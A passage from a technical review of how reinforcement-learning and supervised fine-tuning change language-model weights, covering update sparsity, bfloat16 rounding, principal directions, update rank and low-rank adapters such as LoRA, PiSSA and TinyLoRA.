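- The PRIME model scored 72.2% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8%.

In these runs, models trained with most of their weights frozen did at least as well on every benchmark and difficulty level as models trained without freezing. The gain for PRIME was 12 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

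That result can occur without a special subnetwork. If the model computes with 16-bit weights, a movement that never changes a weight's stored value has no effect on the model's answers, so freezing that weight makes no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, across 21 saved checkpoints from a PRIME run, 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed but returned to their starting values, and 20% were different at the end. In a run like this, freezing all the weights outside the 20% would remove only the temporary changes in the 8%.

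Yu and colleagues ran a more demanding test for on-policy distillation, checking whether the subnetwork trains better than other sets of weights of the same size.

| Weights that training could change | Language model, competition mathematics | Vision-language model, geometry |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.5% | 55.7% |
| Those that changed in a full run | 35.1% | 54.2% |
| A random set of the same size | 32.9% | 52.3% |

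These are the highest scores reached during training. The random sets did slightly worse. In a separate evaluation, the language model scored about 27% before training, so the random set achieved most of the gain.

Rounding also puts the random sets at a disadvantage. If the learned mask covers a fifth of the model, nearly all the weights in it can change, because they changed before. A random set of the same size contains mostly larger weights, so perhaps only a fifth of the set, or 4% of the model, would change.

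Zhu and colleagues tested masks chosen from the parent model alone. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, they trained only small weights, which made up 59% of the linear layers. After 320 steps, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 56.7%, compared with 57.4% when every weight could change and 55.3% for a random mask that covered 74%. After 500 steps, the scores were 57.8%, 58.6% and 56.9% respectively. Training small weights gave slightly higher scores than training a larger random set, but gaps of about one point between individual runs are weak evidence.

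### Shared positions, different directions

Two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. The usual measure of how closely the directions of two updates match is cosine similarity, which is 0 when the updates are orthogonal, or at right angles. Suppose two runs each change the same four weights, one by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the other by (+1, −1, +1, −1). Their masks overlap completely, but the products of the changes are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which sum to zero, so the cosine similarity is zero.

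Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RLVR models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. The models in each pair had the same parent and were both trained on mathematics, yet their updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports cosine similarities near zero between reinforcement-learning updates.

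This fits the weight-size explanation. The calculation above reproduces most of the observed overlap in masks, even though it assumes independent movements, whose cosine similarity would be almost exactly zero. The updates cannot be pure noise, since the models improved, but the part they share may be small compared with the sampling noise.

Near zero is also not the same as zero. For two unrelated updates to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the cosine similarity would typically be within about 0.0002 of zero, so even a value of 0.01 would be clear evidence of a common direction. *To Mix or To Merge* reports modest but positive similarities between its five runs at the positions that both runs changed. Mathematics, coding and science were more similar to each other than to instruction following or tool use, a difference that the masks had not shown. (The researchers compressed each update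 to 256 numbers before comparing them, which adds an error of around 0.06 to a single comparison.)

Orthogonality alone doesn't determine whether merging works. Wu and colleagues interpret orthogonality as a sign that each run finds its own "shortcut" through the space of possible weights, and they use this to explain why merging two RLVR models lowered accuracy in their tests. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that near-zero similarity is harmless because the updates do not interfere. The five models in *To Mix or To Merge* also merged well. Several merging methods reached an average of 60% to 61% on nine benchmarks, about the same as one model trained on all five kinds of task.

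Runs on the same data have more in common. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* compares the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, with a score of 1 if they span the same space. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 0.28 and two SFT runs scored 0.32, while SFT scored 0.04 against random directions. The measure ignores sign, so two runs can score high even if they change the weights in opposite ways along the same directions. In a second small model, runs on different data scored 0.12 to 0.13, while runs that differed only in seed scored 0.34 to 0.51. The directions of an update may therefore contain more information about the training data than its mask, which was almost the same for every kind of task in *To Mix or To Merge*.

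## Whether updates avoid the principal directions of the weights

Zhu and colleagues claim that RLVR updates avoid the principal directions of the weights and that SFT updates target them. If so, an auditor could examine the direction of an update as well as count the changed weights.

### The second gate

The first gate in their theory limits how much one step can change the model's outputs, which limits the step's length, and the second concerns the step's direction. Pretraining leaves each matrix with a few directions that are much stronger than the rest. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026; a different Zhu) examined 12 series of public checkpoints. Its figures imply that the strongest direction typically accounts for 0.5% to 0.9% of the sum of a matrix's squared weights. In a matrix with 4,096 directions, the average direction accounts for 0.02%.

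Zhu and colleagues argue that moving the weights along strong directions changes the outputs a lot. A step that is allowed to change the outputs only slightly can therefore move the weights further along weak directions, where curvature is low.

The argument has a gap, because a limit on output change allows longer steps in low-curvature directions but doesn't push the weights that way. The gradient determines the direction, and the curvature here is the average squared gradient of log π(y|x) along a direction. Individual gradients are therefore typically largest where curvature is high, so plain gradient steps would tend to favour high-curvature directions. Adam partly evens this out, but only by rescaling the step for each weight separately. Whether RLVR updates avoid the principal directions therefore has to be measured.

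### Three measures

The first measure is the rotation of the principal directions. Let the columns of U₀ be the k strongest output directions of a matrix before training, and those of U₊ the k strongest afterwards. The principal angles θ₁ to θₖ between the two sets are given by

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(U₀ᵀU₊),

where σᵢ means the i-th singular value. With k = 1, this is simply the angle between the old top direction and the new one. The same formula applies to the input directions.

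The second is the normalised shift of the singular values,

‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖,

where σ(W) is the list of all the singular values of W. If the values 10 and 1 become 10.1 and 1, the shift is 0.1/10.05, or about 1%.

The third returns to individual weights. Zhu and colleagues rebuild each matrix from its k strongest directions and call the entries that are largest in this reconstruction principal weights. They then calculate

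overlap = (principal weights that changed) / (all weights that changed).

If half of all weights are principal, the overlap expected by chance is 50%. A principal weight need not be large. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has a rank-1 reconstruction in which every entry is 2, so the weights of 1 are as principal as the weights of 3.

Zhu and colleagues used the first two measures on three sets of checkpoints:

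- Klear-Reasoner, which its developers trained from Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT and then by RLVR.
- Two models that one project trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base, one by SFT and one by RLVR, with similar results on mathematics.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, itself a product of SFT, and a long RLVR run that started from it.

In all three, RLVR barely turned the principal directions and barely changed the singular values, while SFT changed both much more. The paper shows these results in plots but gives no average angles or shifts. On the third measure, RLVR changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues report similar patterns in models trained as agents or on human preferences.

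### What Wedin's bound proves

The theoretical support comes from a theorem that Per-Åke Wedin published in 1972. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use, it says that

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁),

where θ is the largest principal angle, ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update, and the denominator is the gap between the k-th singular value of the parent matrix and the next one.

Take a matrix with singular values 10 and 1, so that the gap is 9. An update of norm 0.1 can turn the top direction by an angle whose sine is at most 0.1/9, which is about 0.6 degrees. An update of norm 1 can turn it by about 6 degrees. (The textbook version measures the gap partly on the updated matrix, which loosens the second limit to about 7 degrees.)

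Like the first gate's bound on step length, this bound applies equally to SFT. It is also weak when neighbouring singular values are close, as they often are in a matrix with thousands of them. If the top two values were 10 and 9.95, an update of the same norm, 0.1, could turn the top direction by any angle.

Small angles don't show avoidance either. Suppose the matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and consider three updates of norm 0.1.

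| Rows of ΔW | Turn of the top direction | Shift of singular values |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0) | 0° | 1.0% |
| (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0) | 0.64° | 0.02% |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) | 0° | 1.0% |

Both measures give the same score to the first update, which lies entirely along the principal direction, and the last, which avoids it completely. To test for avoidance, researchers would have to measure how much of the update lies in the principal directions and compare that amount with the amount for a random update of the same size.

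The paper's theorem proves that a small enough update cannot turn well-separated principal directions very far. This is narrower than the title's claim that RLVR "provably learns off the principals".

### The SFT updates were much larger

The bound depends on the size of the update, so a fair comparison of SFT and RLVR needs updates of about the same norm. Zhu and colleagues did not match the norms, and measurements by Qi and colleagues on several of the same checkpoints show how much they differ. In the next table, size is the update's norm as a share of the parent's norm. Shift is the largest change in any singular value as a share of the matrix's top singular value, averaged over matrices. The last column is shift divided by size.

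| Parent | Training | Size | Shift | Shift / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT (Klear) | 29.0% | 8.63% | 0.30 |
| Klear SFT checkpoint | RLVR | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT (DeepSeek distillation) | 19.2% | 7.92% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, first run | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, second run | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.04 |
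| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.04 |

Klear's SFT update was 145 times as large as its RLVR update, so a much larger rotation is unsurprising whatever directions the two favoured.

The last two rows come closest to a comparison at equal size, because the models share a parent and their updates are almost equally large. One used SFT and the other RAFT, which trains on the model's own filtered answers. Singular values shifted twice as much under SFT as under RAFT, but both shifts are tiny, and the SFT shift varied between matrices by as much as its average. This pair gives no sign that SFT works in a separate regime, though the comparison doesn't cover angles.

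Relative to their length, the two large SFT updates shifted the singular values several times as much as the RLVR updates that followed them, so the size of an update does not fully explain how much it shifts them. Qi and colleagues also calculated the share of each update that only strengthens or weakens existing singular directions. It was 15% for Klear's SFT stage and 20% for the DeepSeek distillation, but at most 1.1% in the other nine SFT stages and at most 0.1% in 14 of 17 reinforcement-learning or preference stages. Two of Zhu and colleagues' three SFT examples are therefore the most extreme of the eleven SFT stages, and both involved heavy distillation.

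In those two cases, the singular values mostly grew or shrank by a common factor. Multiplying a matrix by 1.1 increases its singular values by 10% but leaves its singular vectors unchanged, so a large spectral shift need not mean that SFT has changed those vectors.

To test whether the changes in strength matter, Qi and colleagues then removed them from each model's update and measured the resulting accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had raised accuracy by at least a point, the altered model scored no more than 4.3 points below the model with the full update. The exception was the DeepSeek distillation, which lost 20.3 points and often repeated its reasoning without reaching an answer. The rest of the update accounted for most of the improvement after both SFT and reinforcement learning.

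### A probable mistake about the 14B parent

The pair of 14-billion-weight models should be the best test because the same project trained both. Qi and colleagues report that the two updates are nearly identical, with sizes of 8.4% for SFT and 8.25% for RLVR and a cosine similarity of 0.982. They conclude that the algorithm has almost no effect on direction when the data and amount of compute match.

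A more likely explanation is that Qi and colleagues used the wrong parent model. They subtract Qwen3-14B, which had already been post-trained, whereas Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the parent. Zhu and colleagues also found that 68.3% of the RLVR model's weights were bit-identical to the base model's, which would be very unlikely if the base model were not the parent.

If the base model is the parent, both differences that Qi and colleagues computed contain the same large gap between Qwen3-14B and its base. Suppose that gap has a size of 8.25%, the RLVR update is negligible, and the SFT update is at right angles to the gap. The cosine similarity would then be 8.25/8.4, or 0.982, as reported. The SFT update would have a size of √(8.4² − 8.25²), about 1.6%.

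The same mistake probably explains the other unusually large reinforcement-learning update in their data, an 8.1% update to an 8-billion-weight research agent whose parent the two papers also disagree about. Subtracting the wrong parent can make a small RLVR update look like a large SFT update. If the 1.6% estimate is right, the SFT update in the 14B pair was also much larger than the RLVR update, which was probably a few tenths of a percent at most, like the other RLVR updates that left a similar share of weights unchanged.

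### Comparing the updates with each other

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares weight updates from several methods, which bears on the claim that SFT and reinforcement learning change separate parts of weight space. Across 144 attention matrices, the smallest angle between the ten strongest output directions of the SFT update and those of an offline GRPO update had a median of 18.5 degrees, compared with 54.6 degrees for SFT and DPO. Unrelated sets of directions in matrices this large would be nearly at right angles, so SFT and offline GRPO shared at least one strong direction. But offline GRPO learns from stored responses, so the result may not apply to a model that generates its own responses as it trains.

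*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that subspaces rotated faster under GRPO than under SFT at small learning rates, and that the difference narrowed as the learning rate rose. The study probably measures the directions of the LoRA update itself, which can rotate quickly while those of the pretrained matrix hardly move, so it probably doesn't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning causes less rotation.

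### Principal weights and rounding

The overlap between changed weights and principal weights seems to be more direct evidence of avoidance, but rounding can distort it. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides most changes to large weights, so an update that favors no direction could still appear to avoid principal weights.

We can estimate the effect from the mask sizes that Zhu and colleagues give for their 1.5-billion-weight model. Half of the weights in the linear layers are principal, and 58.6% are in a mask of small weights. A third mask, of weights that are non-principal or small, contains 74.0%. If both masks use the same set of small weights, 24.0% of all weights are both principal and small.

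| | Small | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 24.0% | 26.0% | 50% |
| Non-principal | 34.6% | 15.4% | 50% |
| Total | 58.6% | 41.4% | 100% |

Among large weights, 63% are principal, compared with 41% of small ones. If rounding hid every change to a large weight and training changed small weights at random, 41% of the visible changes would fall on principal weights. That is below the 50% expected by chance, even though the training had no directional bias.

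Zhu and colleagues partly recognise this. They note that many of the principal weights that changed were small, and they repeat the measurement without them. The overlap drops further, which they treat as stronger avoidance. But the repeated measurement counts only weights that are both principal and large, and rounding is most likely to hide changes to those weights. In the imagined run, the overlap would fall to zero, compared with 26% by chance.

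A better control would compare principal and non-principal weights of the same size. If RLVR changed fewer of the principal ones, rounding could not explain the difference.

The measure also cannot show that SFT targets principal weights. Klear's SFT stage changed 99.4% of all weights, so if half of the weights are principal, the overlap must be between 49.7% and 50.3% whether or not SFT targets them. For this part of the claim, Zhu and colleagues rely largely on earlier work in which restricting SFT to principal weights gave good results. Those results don't show that SFT targets principal weights when it can change every weight.

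### Training only some of the weights

Interventions provide stronger evidence. In the RLVR experiment where they trained only small weights, Zhu and colleagues also tested masks based on principal weights. The table compares the average benchmark scores.

| Weights that training could change | Share of linear layers | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
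| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst scores at both points and moved the model's output probabilities away from the parent's most slowly. Training only the weights that were non-principal or small followed full training most closely on that measure, and after 500 steps it nearly matched the full run's score. Zhu and colleagues say this run trained roughly 70% of the parameters.

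The fairest comparison is between training the principal half of the weights and training the non-principal half, because both contain the same number of weights. Training the non-principal half gave scores about 1.5 points higher. At 500 steps, most of that difference came from AIME 2024, a 30-problem exam, where training the non-principal half gave 38.6% and training the principal half gave 34.1%. On AMC 2023, training the principal half gave a slightly higher score. Each AIME score is averaged over 64 attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers, but each mask seems to have had only one training run.

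Rounding is again a possible explanation. By the estimate above, 69% of the non-principal weights are small, compared with 48% of the principal ones. A run restricted to principal weights therefore has fewer weights that can easily change in 16 bits, and it would learn more slowly even if direction made no difference. The result for the small-weight mask fits this explanation, because that mask ignores principal directions but scored higher after 320 steps than the mask designed around them.

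### Starting LoRA from the principal directions

PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, gave Zhu and colleagues another test. Ordinary LoRA starts with one of its thin matrices at zero, so the update is zero at first and can then grow in any direction. PiSSA instead takes the r strongest directions out of the pretrained matrix and trains those, while the remainder stays frozen. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) gives its starting values as

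B₀ = UᵣΣᵣ^½ and A₀ = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ,

where Uᵣ and Vᵣ hold the r strongest output and input directions and Σᵣ holds their singular values. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), rank-1 PiSSA would train the part whose entries are all 2 and freeze the part with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The 2025 report on rank-1 LoRA suggested that PiSSA might do better than ordinary LoRA. Zhu and colleagues predicted that it would not, because PiSSA forces training into directions that RLVR avoids. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight model for 200 steps with each method, using ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates of 1×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁵ and 1×10⁻⁴. They repeated the test at rank 64 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA in either model, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early.

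The prediction held, but PiSSA also takes larger steps. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, one plain gradient step changes the matrix by approximately

−η(G A₀ᵀA₀ + B₀B₀ᵀG).

PiSSA's starting matrices contain the square roots of the singular values, so both terms grow with the singular values. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* compares PiSSA with OLoRA, which starts from the same principal directions but gives them unit length. It proves that, for small learning rates, PiSSA's first step is at least about σᵣ times as long as OLoRA's, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value among the r directions. With Adam, the factor should be closer to √σᵣ. If σᵣ is 4, for example, these factors are 4 and 2. Ordinary LoRA starts with B₀ at zero, so the second term is initially zero, which also reduces its step size.

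The collapse at high learning rates may therefore have happened because the steps were too long, rather than because of their direction. PiSSA's failure to beat LoRA at lower rates is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't prove that LoRA finds better directions.

MiLoRA seems like the natural counterpart to PiSSA because it starts from the r weakest directions, according to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026). But if it scales its starting vectors by the square roots of their singular values, its steps would be too short for the same reason that PiSSA's are too long. A clean test would start one run from the strongest directions and another from the weakest, with unit-length vectors in both.

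### Changing the direction and keeping the length

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, measured direction one update at a time and compared it with chance. They split each update into the part that avoids the k strongest directions on both the input and output sides, and everything else. For a random update to a matrix with m rows and n columns, the expected share of the squared update in the first part is

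(m − k)(n − k) / mn.

Averaged over training, the measured share was 93.8% for Qwen3-8B and 97.7% for GLM4-9B. Yang and colleagues say this agrees with earlier reports that reinforcement learning avoids principal directions. However, these percentages are evidence of avoidance only if they exceed the chance level, which is high because almost all of a large matrix lies outside its few strongest directions. With k = 8, the value they use in their training method, a random update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would have a share of 99.6%. If they also used k = 8 for the measurement, the updates overlapped with the principal directions more than random updates would. The Qwen3-8B figure would match chance only if k were about 130.

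Their interventions are more informative. They took a GRPO update to Qwen3-8B from step 150 of training on tool use and enlarged the part that overlaps with the principal directions, while keeping the update's length in each layer fixed. Accuracy fell steadily as that part grew. Removing it raised accuracy above the original 56.89%, and adding movement in principal directions did much more harm than adding the same amount in random ones. Size cannot explain these differences, because the lengths matched.

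Yang and colleagues then built the restriction into training. GCPO multiplies a LoRA update on both sides by projections that remove anything reading from or writing to the eight strongest directions. They report the following scores for GLM4-9B on the MATH500 benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| LoRA, unrestricted | 72.3% |
| LoRA, principal directions removed | 74.6% |
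| Random directions only | 66.5% |
| Principal directions only | 62.6% |

Removing the principal directions improved the result by about two points, more than the variation between training seeds. Training inside them left the model worse than before. The last two rows are more comparable to each other than to the row above them, assuming both confined the update to equally small spaces.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning does not need the strongest directions and that large movements along them can do damage, but it doesn't show that ordinary training avoids them. Yang and colleagues observed repeated bursts of above-chance overlap with these directions during ordinary GRPO, often before accuracy declined. Their full-weight GRPO runs may have been unusually unstable, since on GLM4-9B they ended with lower mathematics and coding scores than the untrained model.

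SFT can also avoid the principal directions. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty for drift within the dominant directions of the pretrained weights, so a developer who uses it could produce an SFT checkpoint with the small rotation that Zhu and colleagues associate with RLVR.

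## The rank of the update

Full reinforcement learning produces sparse updates, which leave most of a model's stored weights unchanged, but these updates have almost the highest rank possible. This is true even though LoRA can match full reinforcement learning with an update of rank 1.

### Why a sparse update can have full rank

If training changes 1% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, at random positions, it changes about 168,000 entries, or about 41 per row. The update lacks full rank only if some combination of its rows cancels exactly, which practically never happens when each row has about 41 unrelated values at random positions. The simplest way to lose rank would be a row with no changes, and the chance of that for any given row is 0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about one in 10¹⁸.

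The same number of changes can have a much lower rank if they all fall in a few rows.

| Update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Unchanged entries | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of entries, scattered at random | 99% | 4,096 |
| 41 complete rows | 99% | 41 at most |
| Rank-1 LoRA, before rounding | about 0% | 1 |

Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of every matrix's update in four models for their 2025 study and averaged the results.

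| Model | Algorithm | Weights changed | Mean rank, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 18.6% | 99.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 23.0% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 31.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | 18.8% | 99.2% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning selects a small set of weights that can still span nearly the whole space of possible updates. Changes confined to a few rows or columns could not produce ranks this high, so the bands that Zhu and colleagues found must have more changes than their surroundings but cannot contain all of them. We can learn little else from the ranks, because almost any scattered update would have them. They may fall a fraction of a percent short of full rank only because software has to treat singular values below some tiny cut-off as zero, and a large random matrix has a few values that small.

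### How many directions carry most of the change

Numerical rank counts even the tiniest singular values, so in *Do We Need Adam?* Mukherjee and colleagues use an effective rank, the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ 0.99,

where σ₁ to σₙ are the update's singular values from largest to smallest. If the values are 10, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 102. The first accounts for 98.0% of that total and the first two for 99.0%, so the effective rank is 2, while the numerical rank is 3.

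They averaged this measure over all the weight matrices in models trained by GRPO.

| Model and task | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 88.5 | 85.0 | 25.9 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 87.8 | 87.8 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 87.9 | not reported | not reported | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic puzzles | 87.0 | not reported | not reported | 25.6 |

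The paper's table gives no unit for these values, but they are almost certainly percentages of the maximum rank. They are nearly the same for both models, even though most matrices in the larger model have twice as many rows and columns.

The AdamW update's effective rank, at 88% of the maximum, is almost as high as that of pure noise. By a standard result on random matrices, a matrix of independent random numbers would have an effective rank of about 77% of the maximum if it is square and about 95% if it is three times as long in one direction as in the other. Averaged over the matrix shapes in Qwen3-8B, this gives roughly 90%.

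The update cannot be only noise, since the models improved. But a 99% threshold can hide a strong direction within a noisy update. Suppose half of an update's squared size lies in a single direction and the other half is random. In a large square matrix, its effective rank would still be about 71%, because thousands of weak directions are needed to reach 99% of the total. An inspector would learn more by measuring how much of the squared size lies in the top few directions.

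SGD's much lower values probably have two causes. One is that SGD doesn't adjust for gradient size. Adam and RMSProp do this by dividing the update entry by entry, which can raise its rank. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 1. Dividing each entry by the matching entry of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which has rank 2. Updates from the two optimizers that make this adjustment have effective ranks of 85% to 88%, compared with 24% to 26% for the two that don't.

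The other cause is the extreme sparsity of SGD's updates. A matrix cannot have a higher rank than its number of non-zero entries. In the Qwen3-8B run, SGD changed about 0.01% of the weights, which is about 1,700 entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so the rank could be at most about 41% of the maximum. This limit doesn't explain everything, because on Qwen3-1.7B, SGD changed nearly three times as many weights on the puzzles as on mathematics, yet the effective rank was almost the same.

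Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the gap between SGD and AdamW was smaller in a Llama model.

### How small a rank is enough

An update can have a higher rank than the task requires. To find out how much rank is required, researchers have to limit the rank before training and see whether training still works.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the 2025 report that Zhu and colleagues cite, did this for ranks from 1 to 512. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, trying a range of learning rates for each rank. At the best learning rate, even rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full training, within noise. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems gave similar results. At every rank, the models learned at almost the same pace, and their responses grew longer as they began to backtrack and check their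 work.

The report attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. If the reward only marks a response as right or wrong, each response supplies at most one bit. In SFT, every token of the example response carries information, so a response of several thousand tokens can supply thousands of bits. In the Llama experiment, the model generated 32 responses to each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA for this model has about 3 million trainable parameters, almost ten for every bit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million responses, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce its results.

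The figure of 320,000 bits is an upper limit. If the model gets one problem in four right, for example, each reward supplies about 0.8 bits rather than one. The limit applies only to the information a model can learn from the rewards. The weight update also contains information from random sampling, because the gradient depends on which responses the model sampled. This would explain how a task can need only a rank-1 update while full training produces one with an effective rank of 88%.

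Zhu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, arguing that a low-rank adapter can approximate updates that avoid the principal directions, "at least in the short run". But an update that avoids those directions can still have high rank, and a rank-1 matrix cannot closely approximate one with an effective rank of 88%. The adapter presumably reproduces the part of the update that improves the answers and omits most of the rest.

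SFT does not always need a high rank either, because the rank it needs depends on how much the model has to learn from the data. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full SFT on small and medium-sized datasets. Low-rank adapters kept learning on larger datasets, but more slowly once the data exceeded their capacity.

### Adapters with a few hundred numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank-1 LoRA. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the r strongest directions of each weight matrix and trains only a short list of numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which determines the update

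ΔW = UᵣΣᵣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵣᵀ.

Uᵣ, Σᵣ and Vᵣ are defined as in PiSSA but stay fixed, as do the random P matrices. In the earlier example with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the strongest direction contributes a matrix whose entries are all 2. With r = u = 1 and P₁ = 1, if training sets v₁ to 0.05, the update adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to every weight and raises the top singular value from 4 to 4.2.

Several matrices can share one list of trained numbers, so the length of the list is not the rank of the update. Training only 13 numbers still changes every adapted matrix, and each matrix's update can have any rank up to r. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, 196 in all, so the 196-number setting probably trains one number per matrix.

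The next table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training.

| Trained numbers | Average score | Share of full training's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | none |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The scores for no training and full training come from another group's report, so differences in testing may affect the last column. Other models needed more trained parameters. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the gain from full training, and training 100,352 recovered 80%.

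Morris and colleagues also compared GRPO with SFT on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GRPO scored higher with the same number of trained parameters. With 13 parameters, GRPO reached 91% and SFT 83%; with 120, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. Their text gives 76% for the untrained model, which would mean that both methods helped. But their table gives 88.2% for the untrained 7B model and 76.0% for the 3B one, so the text may quote the wrong baseline. If 88.2% is right, GRPO with 13 parameters gained about 3 points rather than 15, and SFT made the model worse.

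Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more capacity because nothing in an example response shows which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers correlate with reward, and the effects of other features average out over many samples. But their SFT runs used fixed answers, and they note that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

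These experiments also show how loose the information limit is. The GSM8K run covered 7,500 problems three times with four responses each, so its rewards supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the thirteen trained 16-bit numbers can store only 208 bits. The model must already have been able to solve many of the problems, and training made it do so more reliably. Qwen may be unusual in this. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed more trained numbers for the same task, and they suggest that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement-learning tests for a related reason.

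TinyLoRA also complicates the claim about principal directions. It changes each matrix only along that matrix's strongest directions, where Zhu and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to do badly, yet it recovered most of the gain in the 7B-Instruct model. Yang and colleagues got the opposite result when they confined GLM4-9B's training to its principal directions, so the outcome may depend on the model or on how the method scales its steps.

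### Rounding can hide a low rank

A LoRA update's low rank is obvious if the developer publishes B and A as separate files. But developers often merge the adapter into the model by computing W + BA and saving the sum in bfloat16. An inspector who subtracts the parent's weights from this checkpoint gets the rounded update, which usually has a much higher numerical rank than BA.

Before the merge, every weight is exactly equal to a value the storage format can represent, so its stored value changes only if the adapter moves it by more than about half the spacing between such values. Suppose the parent matrix has rows near (0.05, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.05), and LoRA adds 0.0001 to all four weights. Near 0.05, half the spacing is 0.00012, so rounding removes the change. Near 0.001, the full spacing is only 0.0000076, so rounding barely alters the change.

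| | Rows of the update | Singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | (0.0001, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.0002 and 0 | 1 |
| After rounding | (0, 0.000099) and (0.000099, 0) | 0.000099 and 0.000099 | 2 |

In a large matrix, the sizes of the parent's weights determine which changes rounding erases and how far it shifts the rest. Those sizes vary from entry to entry in a way unrelated to B and A. The difference between BA and the stored update is therefore scattered over the whole matrix, which almost always raises the numerical rank to the maximum or close to it.

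Rounding also raises effective rank. One rough calculation uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a rank-8 update whose overall size is 0.1% of the weights', which is typical of reinforcement learning. Merging the update and rounding the result leaves about 78% of the stored weights unchanged. Only about 40% of the stored update's squared size lies in the original eight directions, and its effective rank rises from 0.2% to roughly 70% of the maximum. An update ten times as large would still have an effective rank of about 25% of the maximum. LoRA can therefore produce a checkpoint whose update looks sparse and close to full rank, much like one from reinforcement learning that trains all the weights.

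The low rank still shows in the singular values. In the same calculation, the eight largest are about nine times the size of the next one, and the rest decline smoothly, as they would for noise. This gap shrinks and eventually disappears as the rank increases or the update gets smaller.

Morris and colleagues ran into a related problem during training. Their software for generating responses could not run such small adapters, so they merged the adapter into the model's weights for generation and kept it separate for computing gradients. The two versions of the model gave slightly different probabilities, and they corrected for the difference by reweighting the responses.

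### Does rank separate reinforcement learning from SFT?

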